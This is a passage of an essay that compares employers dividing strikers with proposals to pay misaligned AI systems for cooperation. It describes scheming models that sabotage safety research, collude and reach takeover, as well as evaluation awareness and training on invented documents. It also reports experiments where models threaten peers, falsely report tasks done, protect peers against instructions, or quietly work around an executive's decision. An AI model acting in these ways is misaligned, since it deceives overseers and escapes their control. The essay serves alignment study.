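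They agreed instead not to give a synthetic performer a role that a human could play unless it brought "significant additional value" to the production. A producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value even compared with a digital replica, an AI copy of a real performer who has consented and is paid. This is closer to Bonacich's caste system, since it reserves most roles for people and leaves synthetic performers the roles a person could not play. The contract does not define "significant additional value". If a producer breaks the rules, an arbitrator can award the union more than a human would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The union's chief negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, a delay that would also deter producers. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections.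 Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42 percent of the members who voted approved the deal.

Other unions have tried to protect jobs directly. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) has collected examples from colleges and universities. At Eastern Illinois University, a 2026 agreement forbids layoffs from union-represented positions "as a direct result" of using generative AI. As worded, the clause protects current employees but would not stop the university from leaving a post empty when someone retires. Like a two-tier contract, it can disadvantage people the employer has not yet hired. An Illinois measure on the same list goes further by forbidding colleges to use AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a faculty member.

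These examples come from unions strong enough to get an agreement. Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, quotes a union official in British Columbia who said employers there were "flat out refusing to bargain AI language" because nobody yet knew what AI was. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that Congress should make bargaining easier, for instance by passing the PRO Act, a bill to strengthen union rights.

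### Software in recent strikes

An employer can also use technology against a strike. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They relied on accounts from workers, the press and legal proceedings, and did not seek out the employers' own statements. One of them had helped organize the Boston campaign. The study is therefore better evidence of what employers can do than of their motives.

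Most of the tactics in the study were ways of watching workers, keeping them apart or flooding them with anti-union messages. About a fifth involved replacing union labor, and in those cases the software mostly helped employers shift the work to other people. When thousands of Amazon workers reportedly struck at eight sites during the 2024 holiday season, the company said it could send orders through other sites. It also used a gig-work app to hire delivery drivers, who probably did not know they were replacing strikers. According to the study, Starbucks used its payment system to make a selective concession, introducing credit card tips only at stores without a union.

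Boston University came closer to using AI as a strikebreaker. During a strike by graduate workers, a leaked email from administrators suggested that generative AI could give feedback on assignments or help run discussions. The university denied that it meant to replace strikers, and Reiber and colleagues found no evidence that it had used AI in this way. They also doubt that such cases will be common, because most employers who could replace workers with AI would probably do so well before a walkout. If so, AI would weaken workers mainly by preventing strikes, and its effect would be hard to find in strike records.

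A studio could use an actor's digital replica while the actor is on strike. The 2026 contract forbids this when the studio would need the actor's consent to use the replica and the actor could refuse to work.

### The case for rewarding cooperative systems

Unlike these disputes, proposals to divide AI systems themselves depend on what the systems want. They mostly concern schemers, researchers' term for misaligned systems that hide their aims. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, details how people might compensate such systems for cooperating.

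It describes a hypothetical misaligned model in March 2028 that can do all of an AI company's software engineering. The model knows it is too weak to seize power, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

Redwood Research argues that people could have won over the earlier model because it had no good alternative. The later model might have had quite different aims, and even if it took power, it might not have rewarded a predecessor with which it had never made an agreement. People, by contrast, were already there and could negotiate openly.

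Under the proposed deal, the company gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. It then trains the model on documents about the deal, so that the model knows about it during other work. In return, the model shows how it is misaligned, stops its sabotage, and reveals security flaws or the signals it would use to collude with other systems. Once people have verified that the model helped, the foundation spends some of the money as the model wishes. It invests the rest until people can judge the model's conduct more reliably.

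The payment could be small if each additional dollar matters less to the system than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training systems to be like this. In its main example, a system with *w* dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. If it puts the chance of being paid at *p*, it prefers a payment of *x* dollars to rebelling when *p*(1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) is greater than 0.5.

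| System's estimate of the chance that people will pay | Smallest sufficient offer, in whole dollars |
|---|---|
| 90% | $82 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |

Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future money at 10 percent a year. A system that valued every additional dollar equally would want more than half the universe. Redwood Research suggests offering more to make up for doubts about payment. That may work with a system that values every dollar equally, but it fails with a risk-averse one, as the bottom row shows.

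A more general argument for optimism, which does not require special deals, is that groups with different aims and unequal power often settle on laws and trade because fighting is destructive. Coordination among AI systems will probably improve gradually, and some systems will be better at it than others, so there is no particular reason to expect all of them to form one bloc against all humans. The main difficulty is that a company's systems may all come from a single training run, which could give them similar aims and make it easier for them to deal with each other than with people.

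### The case that AI systems would side with each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think that trying to control AIs by setting them against each other would fail. In their If Anyone Builds It article *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare people to a few children who rule a city of sociopaths divided into warring factions. The children can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the factions are strong enough to take the chest.

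They also think misaligned systems would lose their last chance to control the future by helping people build a superintelligence that serves human aims. The systems would therefore have the most reason to look for ways to collude just as that work neared completion.

Another argument is that if AI systems deal with each other constantly and with people only occasionally, they have many more chances to offer each other better terms than people do. Rival empires often distrusted each other more than they distrusted the people whose land they wanted, but still agreed on how to divide that land.

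These arguments are strongest against paying systems that could already win a rebellion. *Risk-Averse AIs* largely agrees, since its deals fail once a system thinks it is at least as likely to succeed in rebelling as it is to be paid. The disagreement is mostly about whether there will be a period before then when deals are useful. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is broadly sympathetic to deals but accepts that this period could be very short. If capabilities jump, people might go directly from controlling a system so well that they need no deal to facing one that no affordable deal would stop.

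### The case that the comparison fails

Both sides assume that AI systems resemble workers or political factions enough to choose an ally. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of AI agents only a "partial organizational analogue". The agents divide up tasks, follow routines and check each other's work, as people in a firm do, but motivation, identity, trust and employment do not hold them together. An agent reviews another's work because a prompt assigns it that role and the software permits it, and its operator can copy or reset it with little social consequence.

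If Liu is right, it makes little sense to ask whether an agent is loyal to its workmates. But Liu's theory is about arranging agents to work efficiently, and it assumes that they do not form informal coalitions. Redwood Research is worried about more capable systems that would pursue their own aims across many tasks. Whether such systems will exist is a separate question. The comparison with workers can also hold in some respects and fail in others, so its main conditions are best considered one at a time.

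### Wants that a concession can satisfy

A selective concession works only if the recipient values it. The thirty workers in the earlier example could spend an extra $3 a day on almost anything, so their employer did not need to know what they would buy.

Nobody knows whether AI systems want things the way people do. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, says this may not matter as long as systems "act like they're able to make deals". On this view, an offer works if it changes what a system does and the system responds to whether people keep their promises. Researchers can test both without settling whether the system is conscious.

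Some misaligned systems might cost almost nothing to satisfy, such as one that cared only about getting a high score on its current task. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that it may be wrong to withhold something so cheap from a system that wants it. A developer who gave it unconditionally would then have little left to bargain with. Similarly, an employer who gave all workers good wages and safe jobs would have fewer favors with which to divide them.

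The reward can also encourage the wrong conduct. Transformer notes that if a company pays $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, a system might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests basing payment on an AI's values, for example by paying far more to systems that value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. This would clearly be a selective concession, but it would give every other system a reason to misreport its values.

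### Knowing how others are treated

Favoritism creates resentment only if workers know about it. Ford limited conversation at River Rouge, and pay set by software can make it hard for drivers to compare their earnings. AI developers have much more control over information than these employers do, because they choose a model's training data and often what it can see while it works, so they could reward one system without another ever finding out.

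Developers can also make a model believe false things by training it on large numbers of invented documents, as *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes. The method works reasonably well for plausible claims, and larger models do not seem more resistant to it.

This power makes deals harder, because a model that knows its developer can fake documents, conversations and whole work environments has good reason to doubt any offer. Developers also routinely test models in invented situations. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it may be in a test, could easily mistake a real offer for part of one. Controlling what workers know helps an employer hide unequal treatment, but an employer who wants workers to believe a promise would be better off if they could check it.

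Researchers have proposed two partial remedies. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* seeks rules that would let models trust a company's genuine offers. One version, which Transformer describes, would mark real offers with a tag and compensate models that a company had deceived for a safety test. The tag would work only if the company never lied with it, so the company would have to give up some tests.

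The other remedy relies on the model's expertise. A model that does AI research needs accurate knowledge of the field, including how hard it is to deceive models. It could use that knowledge to judge whether faking a given piece of evidence would cost more than making the payment. The argument is clever, but the developer also supplies the experiments the model would learn from.

### Promises that someone can enforce

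The thirty workers doubted that their premium would outlast the strike, but they could spend the wages they had already received. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or sue. Even if a company opened a bank account for a system and gave it the password, the company or a government could take whatever the system had not spent.

The proposed foundation is meant to help with this, because the AI would have to trust the trustees rather than the company. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and give AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts. But no company can promise how future governments will treat AI. A smaller research group could offer even less, because it does not control the models and could not stop their developer from retraining them.

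*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors payments that people can make immediately and cannot take back, in exchange for help they can check immediately. Such a trade would work for a system that reveals how it has been cheating on a test, but much less well for one that promises never to seize power, because nobody can check that promise until long afterwards.

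A promise made by one instance of an AI model, meaning one running copy, may not bind other instances, which may not even have a record of it. Unions and employers rarely faced this problem, because a worker who agreed to stay during a strike was still the same person the next morning. Training every copy on the terms might solve it, but would also change the party that made the agreement.

### The plant of one hundred, with nearly free replacements

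The employer in the earlier example favored thirty workers because replacing people was expensive. Suppose 100 copies of one AI model do the plant's work and refuse to continue unless the operator gives $2 a day for each of them to causes they favor. This would cost $200 a day, the same as the workers' raise. But the operator can run the plant with 40 fresh copies, each costing an extra 5 cents a day. Since breaking the strike this way costs only $2 a day, the operator would waste money by offering thirty of the old copies $3 each.

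If the fresh copies also refuse, which seems likely if the refusal comes from the model's training, the operator needs a different model. If using one adds $4 a day for each of the 40 jobs, switching costs $160 a day and is still cheaper than giving in. If it adds $6, switching costs $240 a day and giving in is cheaper. An operator who depends on a single model may have no suitable replacement for it, even though its copies can cheaply replace each other.

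People who worry about misaligned AI are usually more concerned about secret sabotage than about a strike. A system that openly refused to work would draw attention to itself, and its developer could retrain it. It would be harder to catch a system that kept working but deliberately did the job badly or hid flaws in the code it wrote. This resembles a secret slowdown by workers, and it is most effective where people cannot easily check the work.

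In that case, people would be paying mainly for information. The operator might need only one system to reveal the sabotage, whereas the employer needed forty workers to stay. That should make AI systems easier to divide than workers if each system decides separately, but not if copies of one model all decide alike.

| What could happen | 100 systems that decide separately | 100 copies that always decide alike |
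|---|---|---|
| More than 60 refuse to work, if each has a 10% chance of refusing | Practically never | 10% |
| At least one informs, if each has a 5% chance of informing | 99.4% | 5% |

Copies that act alike would not need solidarity and would behave more like machines with the same defect. Liu makes the related point that, in ordinary work, adding agents does not add independent judgment if they tend to make the same errors. Real copies would probably fall between the two columns, because they have different instructions and see different things.

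Acting alike can also make a group cheaper to win over. In the earlier example of three workers who feared crossing a picket line alone, the employer had to spend about 12 on unequal offers to be sure of all three. If the three were copies that always made the same choice, none could cross alone, so each would accept slightly more than 2, or about 6 in total. The employer would win either all of them or none, and would gain nothing by favoring one copy over another.

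According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, paying one copy 10 cents a day might be enough for all of them if each cares as much about payments to other copies as about payments to itself. If each cares only about its own payment, every copy must be paid. The paper recommends paying every copy, which is the opposite of a selective concession but still affordable at these rates.

Giving concessions to some AI systems and not others therefore makes more sense when they are different models than when they are copies of one. Redwood Research proposes winning over an earlier model to help against a later one. It also suggests changing major parts of the training between generations, so that misaligned models are less likely to share goals. Hawaii's planters recruited several nationalities for a similar reason, though they had to find workers who already differed rather than create the differences through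 training.

### Changing what the worker wants

Employers could reduce workers' alternatives, as South Africa's government did with taxes and land laws, or try to win workers' sympathy, but they could not directly remove a striker's wish for a raise. AI developers try to do something like that whenever they train a model to behave differently.

Deals with misaligned AI systems matter only if training can fail, so their supporters must explain why a developer that failed to give a model the right aims could still make it suitable for a deal. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that risk aversion is an easier target. Many degrees of it would be enough, and developers can reward it accurately because they can check whether a model chose the safer of two gambles. This is plausible, but the proposal goes beyond bargaining, because the developer would train the model to accept low pay before making it an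 offer.

Retraining also gives a misaligned system a strong reason not to disclose its misalignment, since its developer may use what it reveals to change its aims or keep it out of use. Even if the developer paid the system in full after retraining it, it would be unclear whom the developer was paying. A payment to the causes the old system favored would at least carry out the original bargain, but the retrained system might not want that payment made.

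Workers who informed on a union also took a risk, but they usually expected to be the same people afterwards. A system that cares about its present goals could lose them by confessing, even though the reward was supposed to serve those goals. The foundation would need to keep representing them after no running system still had them.

### Asking models for their views

Some developers have begun to ask models about their preferences. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed to interviewing each publicly released model before retiring it, and to recording the model's views on its own development and use and any preferences about future models. It did not promise to act on these views or preferences. It also promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a model, for at least as long as the company existed.

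In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. It also asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic drew up a standard process and published guidance for those users.

Interviewing AI models before they are retired has something in common with a company union. The company creates the channel, decides what it covers and can refuse any request, as managers at Pueblo could at every step of the grievance procedure. Small requests are the most likely to succeed. But the workers at Pueblo elected their representatives, who met as a group and could later join a strike. A model's interview is more like an employee's exit interview. It does not bring models together, so they could not take it over as steelworkers took over U.S. Steel's employee representation plans.

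Company unions tended to work best when employers had to compete for workers and feared an independent union. A model cannot leave for another developer, and no union represents it. A developer may still listen out of concern for the model's welfare, because the public expects it to, or because it thinks a model with a way to object is less likely to misbehave. The last reason has a little support from an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, described in Transformer, in which offering money changed the model's behavior no more than offering to take its objections to Anthropic's model welfare lead.

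The answers are harder to interpret than they were at Pueblo because a developer's training shapes both what a model prefers and how it describes those preferences. Managers at Pueblo could intimidate a representative, but they had not formed his opinions. Claude Opus 4.8 replied that "even the AI you asked can't certify its own wants" when Transformer's reporter asked what it might want from a deal.

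Retirement may still be a good time to ask a model about sabotage by its copies. Pueblo's representatives had to go back to work under the managers they had questioned, which made many of them cautious. A retired model has no job to protect and few ways left to pursue its aims. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes promising such a model some resources to spend in the future if it reviews its past work and identifies occasions when its copies secretly colluded to sabotage safety research. The model would have to believe the promise, and people would have to find a way to check its answers.

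## What experiments with AI agents have found

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas, usually by giving an AI model an invented job with invented colleagues and recording what it says and does. Nearly all the experiments date from 2026. They use large language models, which are trained on human writing, including a good deal about bosses, unions and strikes, so a model can write like an aggrieved worker without having a grievance.

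### Overwork, unequal pay and stated opinions

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a February 2026 newsletter article from Free Systems, describes an experiment by Hall, Imas and Nguyen with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In each of 3,680 sessions, a model played "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document. The researchers tested every combination of four factors.

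| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The work | The manager accepted it quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without saying what was wrong |
| The pay | Equal credits, or unequal credits based on performance, on a coin flip, or on favoring a human-operated system |
| The manager's manner | Respectful or curt |
| The threat | None, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

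Each model then rated political statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Models whose work the manager kept rejecting rated the system as less legitimate. The shift was 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or at most about 0.3 points. It was clearest in Sonnet, at 0.6 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen overworked session would produce a lower legitimacy rating than a randomly chosen easy one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

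Sonnet was the only model that also became more favorable to labor unions and redistribution. The researchers also asked the models to write tweets and opinion articles, and the words "unionize" and "hierarchy" best distinguished the overworked sessions from the easy ones.

Unequal pay and a rude manager made no large difference. Taken at face value, this counts against the hope that better pay would win AI systems over, and against the idea that favoritism would embitter the systems left out, as Albert and Hahnel expected it to do among human workers.

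But Worker C could not spend the credits, save them or give them away, and it learned how the manager had shared them out only after it had finished the task. A person who loses a coin flip for a bonus misses out on something the money would have bought, while Worker C only had a smaller number beside its name. We would expect little reaction to that even from a model that could respond to a useful wage, so the result hardly bears on the offer to the thirty workers. The rejections were different because the model had to redo the summary each time. They also took up far more of the model's context than a few lines about credits would have, which may explain part of the contrast.

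*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an artificial marketplace from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, then earn or lose money according to what they contribute. Agents with more money can do more, so credits like these would be a better test of how agents respond to a wage. However, the institute designed its marketplace to solve problems in areas such as mathematics and finance, not to find out whose side an agent would take.

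In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall, Imas and Nguyen asked models to write a short note for a future instance of themselves. New instances read the notes and did the easy version of the job. Those with notes from overworked predecessors expressed less faith in the system, on average, than those with notes from the easy sessions. The notes mostly described the work and seldom mentioned politics. In one, a Gemini instance advised the next to look for "mechanisms of recourse or dialogue" and, if it found none, simply to do the task.

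This result is preliminary, but it bears on whether separate copies of a model can share a grievance. Even if copies remember nothing of each other's sessions, they could pass on a grievance, or the terms of a deal, through notes that their operator lets them keep. The operator can read and delete these notes, but Free Systems points out that few operators are likely to check files that agents write for other agents.

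The February experiment did not measure whether overworked models later worked less or did the job badly. In December, *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (Hall, 2026) announced results from outside researchers, including a test of AI agents at work, under the headline "Claude goes on strike". A refusal to work would be better evidence than a survey answer, provided the model had real work to refuse.

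### Talk of unions on Moltbook

Some posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have called for agents to form a union. Readers can't tell from the wording why an agent wrote such a post. People set up the agents and can tell them what to post, so a call to unionize may be an owner's joke. The agent may also be imitating the many human posts on the subject, or replying to another agent that was following instructions.

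Larger samples are more informative than the posts people share. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, collected about 1.08 million Moltbook posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents. They searched the posts for sweeping statements about humans and found candidates in 14,729, or 1.4 percent. They then used an AI model, GPT-5.1, to sort these statements by subject and tone.

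Of the 5,248 statements that judged humans on competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, about 73 percent were negative. More than two-thirds concerned competence, and only 9 percent concerned morality. The typical complaint was that humans are slow, unreliable or limited in their thinking. Workers have often thought their bosses incompetent without wanting to strike, and an agent can likewise post that humans are slow while doing everything its owner asks.

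Xu and colleagues also checked whether agents responded more warmly to regulars in a forum than to newcomers, as people in online communities often do. They found little evidence of this, and the visibility of a post and its author explained the responses better. A union needs members who distinguish between their own side and everyone else, and the agents on Moltbook showed little sign of doing so, at least toward each other.

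### Models in charge of other models

Skilled men who hired their own helpers had a reason to push the helpers hard, because they kept whatever they saved on the helpers' wages. Brazilek, Chaudhary, Lu and Tidmarsh (2026), of the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, put AI models in a somewhat similar position, but with no wage savings to keep.

Each model worked for a fictional analytics company and needed another AI worker, Atlas, to finish a small office task such as tidying a data file. Atlas always politely declined. The model could then write to Atlas again, report the task as done, or report failure. It had to label each message to Atlas with one of nine levels of pressure, the highest of which was threatening Atlas's existence. The model was not instructed to apply pressure.

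| Set-up | Conversations with a threat to Atlas's existence |
|---|---|
| Four other developers' models, no authority over Atlas, list of pressure levels visible | 89 of 120 (74%) |
| Two Anthropic models, same set-up | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Four other developers' models, no authority over Atlas, list hidden | 109 of 240 (45%) |
| Four other developers' models, manager of Atlas, list hidden | 166 of 240 (69%) |

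The other developers were OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Their models made many fewer threats when they could not see the list, so including threats on it may have encouraged them. In the scenario, the researchers also told the models that Atlas faced decommissioning if it did not perform, and some of the threats may have done little more than repeat this. Neither point explains the difference between developers, since Anthropic's models were given the same list and scenario.

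Giving the models the title of manager raised the rate of threats by about half, although the title came with no money. If that holds in real workplaces, an operator could put some AI systems in charge of others with little more than a title, without knowing the preferences of any of them.

Pressing a subordinate hard did not mean that an AI manager was on the operator's side. When the models had no way to report failure honestly, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falsely told their employer that the task was done in at least 20 of 30 conversations. With an honest option, Grok never did so and Gemini did so once, but the option did not make the models press subordinates less hard.

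AI systems also respond to their rank in a hierarchy. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which researchers gave six models paired roles, such as principal and teacher or manager and employee, and generated hundreds of conversations of 10 to 15 exchanges. The lower-ranked agents were easier to persuade and more likely to go along with harmful requests, though some of the effects were subtle. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist on the team, thinks the models are copying patterns in human conversation.

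This is only partly reassuring for people who want to keep AI systems from uniting against them. A chain of command can make one system press another to do the work assigned to it, but the same deference would help a misaligned system at the top of the chain. The thirty workers in the earlier example could take the employer's money and still refuse a foreman's order to cheat the employer.

### Favoritism between models

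Several arguments for dividing AI systems assume that different models will care less about each other than copies of one model do. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo tested this in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using five models in seven simulated workplaces. In one, a model was using all the capacity on a shared computing system, and a newly arrived agent could do nothing unless the model gave up some of its place in the queue. In others, the second agent was struggling with a proof or receiving abusive comments on its work.

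Claude Opus 4.8 behaved considerately toward the other agent 38 percent of the time across all the settings, compared with 27 to 32 percent for the other four models. Opus favored its own family, behaving considerately 48 percent of the time toward Claude models and 36 percent toward others. Gemini also treated its own family better, but Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated the rest.

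The researchers then switched the labels. In a setting where agents competed for resources, Opus gave them to a GPT model labeled as Claude 51 percent of the time, but to a Claude model labeled as GPT only 15 percent of the time. Opus favored agents based on the label, and the underlying model had no significant effect. Opus rarely gave the label as its reason. It usually cited efficiency when it shared with a supposed Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused a supposed outsider.

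An operator may therefore be able to divide AI agents just by changing a label. But a misaligned system could also win favors from other agents by claiming to be related to them.

Job descriptions had an even larger effect. When the researchers told Opus that it was responsible for sharing out capacity among all the agents, it gave way to the other agent about as often as it could. When they told it to get its own service's backlog moving, it almost never gave way. Within each role, family still made some difference, most of all when the instructions described the role only briefly. An operator can apparently make agents much less generous to one another with a sentence or two of instructions, without offering a concession.

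Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent regard" because a model might share a queue out of concern for the other agent, from a general habit of being helpful, or because it assumes they are both working toward the same goal. In a strike, the motive matters mainly because it affects how long the behavior lasts when it requires sacrifice. In one test, Opus could step in when one agent was abusing another, but only by leaving other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose.

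*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reported stronger favoritism. All eight models tested sometimes put another model's interests ahead of their instructions, and did so more for peers that had cooperated with them before. The researchers suggested in Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

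Other researchers have since repeated the main experiments with five models and confirmed that models favored cooperative peers, although the size of the effect sometimes differed a lot. They also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might be fired, and this made no significant difference in the four models they tested. If the models had been acting out of solidarity with other AI systems, they should have favored the AI more than the human. The result fits much better with a general reluctance to harm a good colleague, which might lead a model to protect people too.

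In 2026, outside any experiment, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel and colleagues report that the evaluation organization METR investigated and concluded that the agents had joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own task scores to help the others.

These agents showed something very like solidarity without being paid or compelled. The reason is still disputed. They may have cared about the other agents, or they may have treated the whole group as a single self. Some commentators think the agents learned to give up individual rewards because their training rewarded them as a group. If so, developers who train agents separately might see less of this behavior.

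### When agents compete

The agents in the Hugging Face incident came to share an aim, but even copies of one model can work against each other when their aims differ. In experiments that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups of Claude agents began to collude soon after getting a private channel, and sabotaged one another when they had conflicting objectives. Both results matter for the case of 100 copies that always decide alike. Shared training evidently does not guarantee that copies will act together, because their instructions can conflict. A private channel seems to help agents coordinate, as meetings between plants helped U.S. Steel's employee representatives.

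Working for different people also divides agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people. These were failures of coordination more than acts of loyalty, but they harmed the users. Dividing AI systems to control them may also make them worse at their ordinary work.

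Agents can free-ride as people do. In public goods games, where everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by holding back, most "reasoning" models have chosen to play without an institution that could punish free-riders. They then contributed less and ended up worse off. In other tests that Cassel and colleagues review, recent models tended not to cooperate in such dilemmas unless they had something like a contract. Olson would have predicted much the same of human players. However, models in these games are told to care about their own scores, so the results are better evidence of how well they pursue a goal than of which goals they would pursue without being told.

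The experiment closest to a buy-off is *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which placed twelve models in competitive games and offered them secret tools for colluding at the other players' expense. Agents sometimes acknowledged that a tool was unfair and accepted it anyway. Acceptance also varied with the wording of the offer, and an agent that turned down a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool if the offer didn't mention unfairness.

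Unlike Worker C's credits, these tools were worth having, because they could help an agent win. The experiment therefore supports one part of the case for selective concessions, which is that a model may accept a private advantage over others in its position. But the agents used the tools to side with another agent against their rivals, and no human employer was trying to win them over. The models were also very sensitive to wording, which is a slight problem for supporters of deals, because a system that people can win over with a well-phrased offer may be just as open to one from another AI.

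### Whether agents report each other

One informer may be enough to uncover secret sabotage. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a group of agents through training that rewarded them for their collective results. Throughout, the agents refused to take control from humans or to approve unsafe products, and they almost always recognized what was wrong. But their reporting to humans declined persistently in two of three scenarios. In the third, about whistleblowing, it fell and later recovered to an earlier level.

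By the last stage of training, only 70 percent of the runs that involved a cyberattack contained at least one agent that considered alerting the people in charge of the evaluation. The chance that any given agent would consider this depends on how similarly the agents think. In a group of ten, that chance would be 11 percent if the agents decided independently and 70 percent if they always thought alike.

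*Avalon-M1* suggests that reporting declined because training did not reward agents for telling anyone outside the group. This could happen without the agents becoming loyal to each other, since teams that get credit only for what they produce together have little reason to spend time writing to outsiders. If this explanation is right, developers could probably increase reporting more by rewarding it during training than by offering to pay for reports afterwards.

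### Playing a part

Much of this behavior could be role-play. Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that their overworked models may have taken on the persona of someone with a grinding job, because human writing usually continues such a story that way. They reply that the persona still matters if the model is deciding insurance claims or choosing among job applicants at the time. That is a fair point about consequences, but it doesn't help much with predicting how models will behave, because a persona, unlike a striker's wish for a raise, may vanish with the next set of instructions.

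A model that becomes more cooperative after a raise could also be role-playing, since workers in books and articles generally respond that way. Concessions would then work in situations that resemble those stories but might fail in others, such as a dispute between an AI system and its own successor.

Models' stated opinions are a poor guide to their conduct. In a research scenario described by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), a Claude model working as an office assistant found conflicting safety results about a forthcoming model and took them to a fictional version of the company's chief executive. When he said he had decided to proceed, the assistant replied that it respected his right to decide, then carried on working behind the scenes. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center gave four leading models difficult ethical dilemmas, and the models said they felt conflicted but then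 made sweeping, decisive choices.

If a model says that it respects a decision and then works around it, its promise to keep a bargain is weak evidence by itself that it will do so. A complaint alone also doesn't show how a model will act. A model that writes "unionize" in a tweet has not refused any work, and the opinions in the February experiment might not have affected how Worker C would have done its next task.

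A model that suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may not behave as it would in ordinary use, so even its conduct is hard to interpret. The figures vary greatly.

| Test | Model | How often it showed signs of suspecting a test |
|---|---|---|
| UK government alignment tests, December 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% of cases |
| Pressure on Atlas, as a manager | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 of 30 conversations |
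| Pressure on Atlas, without authority | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 of 30 conversations |
| Treatment of other agents, seven settings | Five models | Under 1% of transcripts |

The first figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The last figure counts only suspicions that a model put into words, and the researchers could read only a summary of most models' reasoning. They think unspoken suspicion may have influenced the results. The newest model in the table has by far the highest figure, so experiments like these will probably become harder to run.

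Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Compassion in Machine Learning found that DeepSeek tended to threaten Atlas in the ten conversations where its reasoning mentioned a test, and says this awareness might even have encouraged the threats. But DeepSeek made such threats in nearly every conversation, so they would be expected in those ten even if suspicion had no effect. Comparing DeepSeek's two roles is more useful. When it had no authority over Atlas, it suspected a test less often but made threats almost as often as when it had authority.

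### Whether better terms would change a model's side

No researcher appears to have published an experiment on whether better terms make an AI system side with people against another AI. Existing tests address this only indirectly. According to Cassel and colleagues, Xie and others found in 2024 that most AI agents sent less money to AI partners than to human ones in trust games. This result is evidence against a natural preference for other AI systems, but the agents were much older models and had no stake in the outcome.

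Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked newer models how they would make a range of strategic decisions about AI. The models generally rejected bargains with rogue AI systems, but some endorsed sabotage by AI systems to prevent a perceived threat from AI. Their answers were also fairly favorable to digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even against people's will, if the gains in welfare were large enough. Gundlach calls the study exploratory and designed it to cost less than $20, and it measured only the models' stated choices.

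A direct test could give a model evidence that another AI was sabotaging their shared work, vary the reward people offer for reporting it, and count how often the model does. The reward would have to be something the model could use or direct, such as computing time or a donation to a cause it chooses. Some sessions should include no offer, because many models might report the sabotage anyway. If 90 percent report it without an offer, a reward can raise the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

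The saboteur should be a copy of the model in some sessions, another developer's model in others, and a human employee in the rest. If the model reports all three equally often, it is enforcing a rule, and its willingness to report an AI is not evidence of which side it is on. Researchers would also have to find out whether the model believed the offer of payment. A model that recognized the test might report the saboteur because it thought the testers wanted it to. The payment would then seem to make no difference, even if it would have mattered a great deal in a real case.
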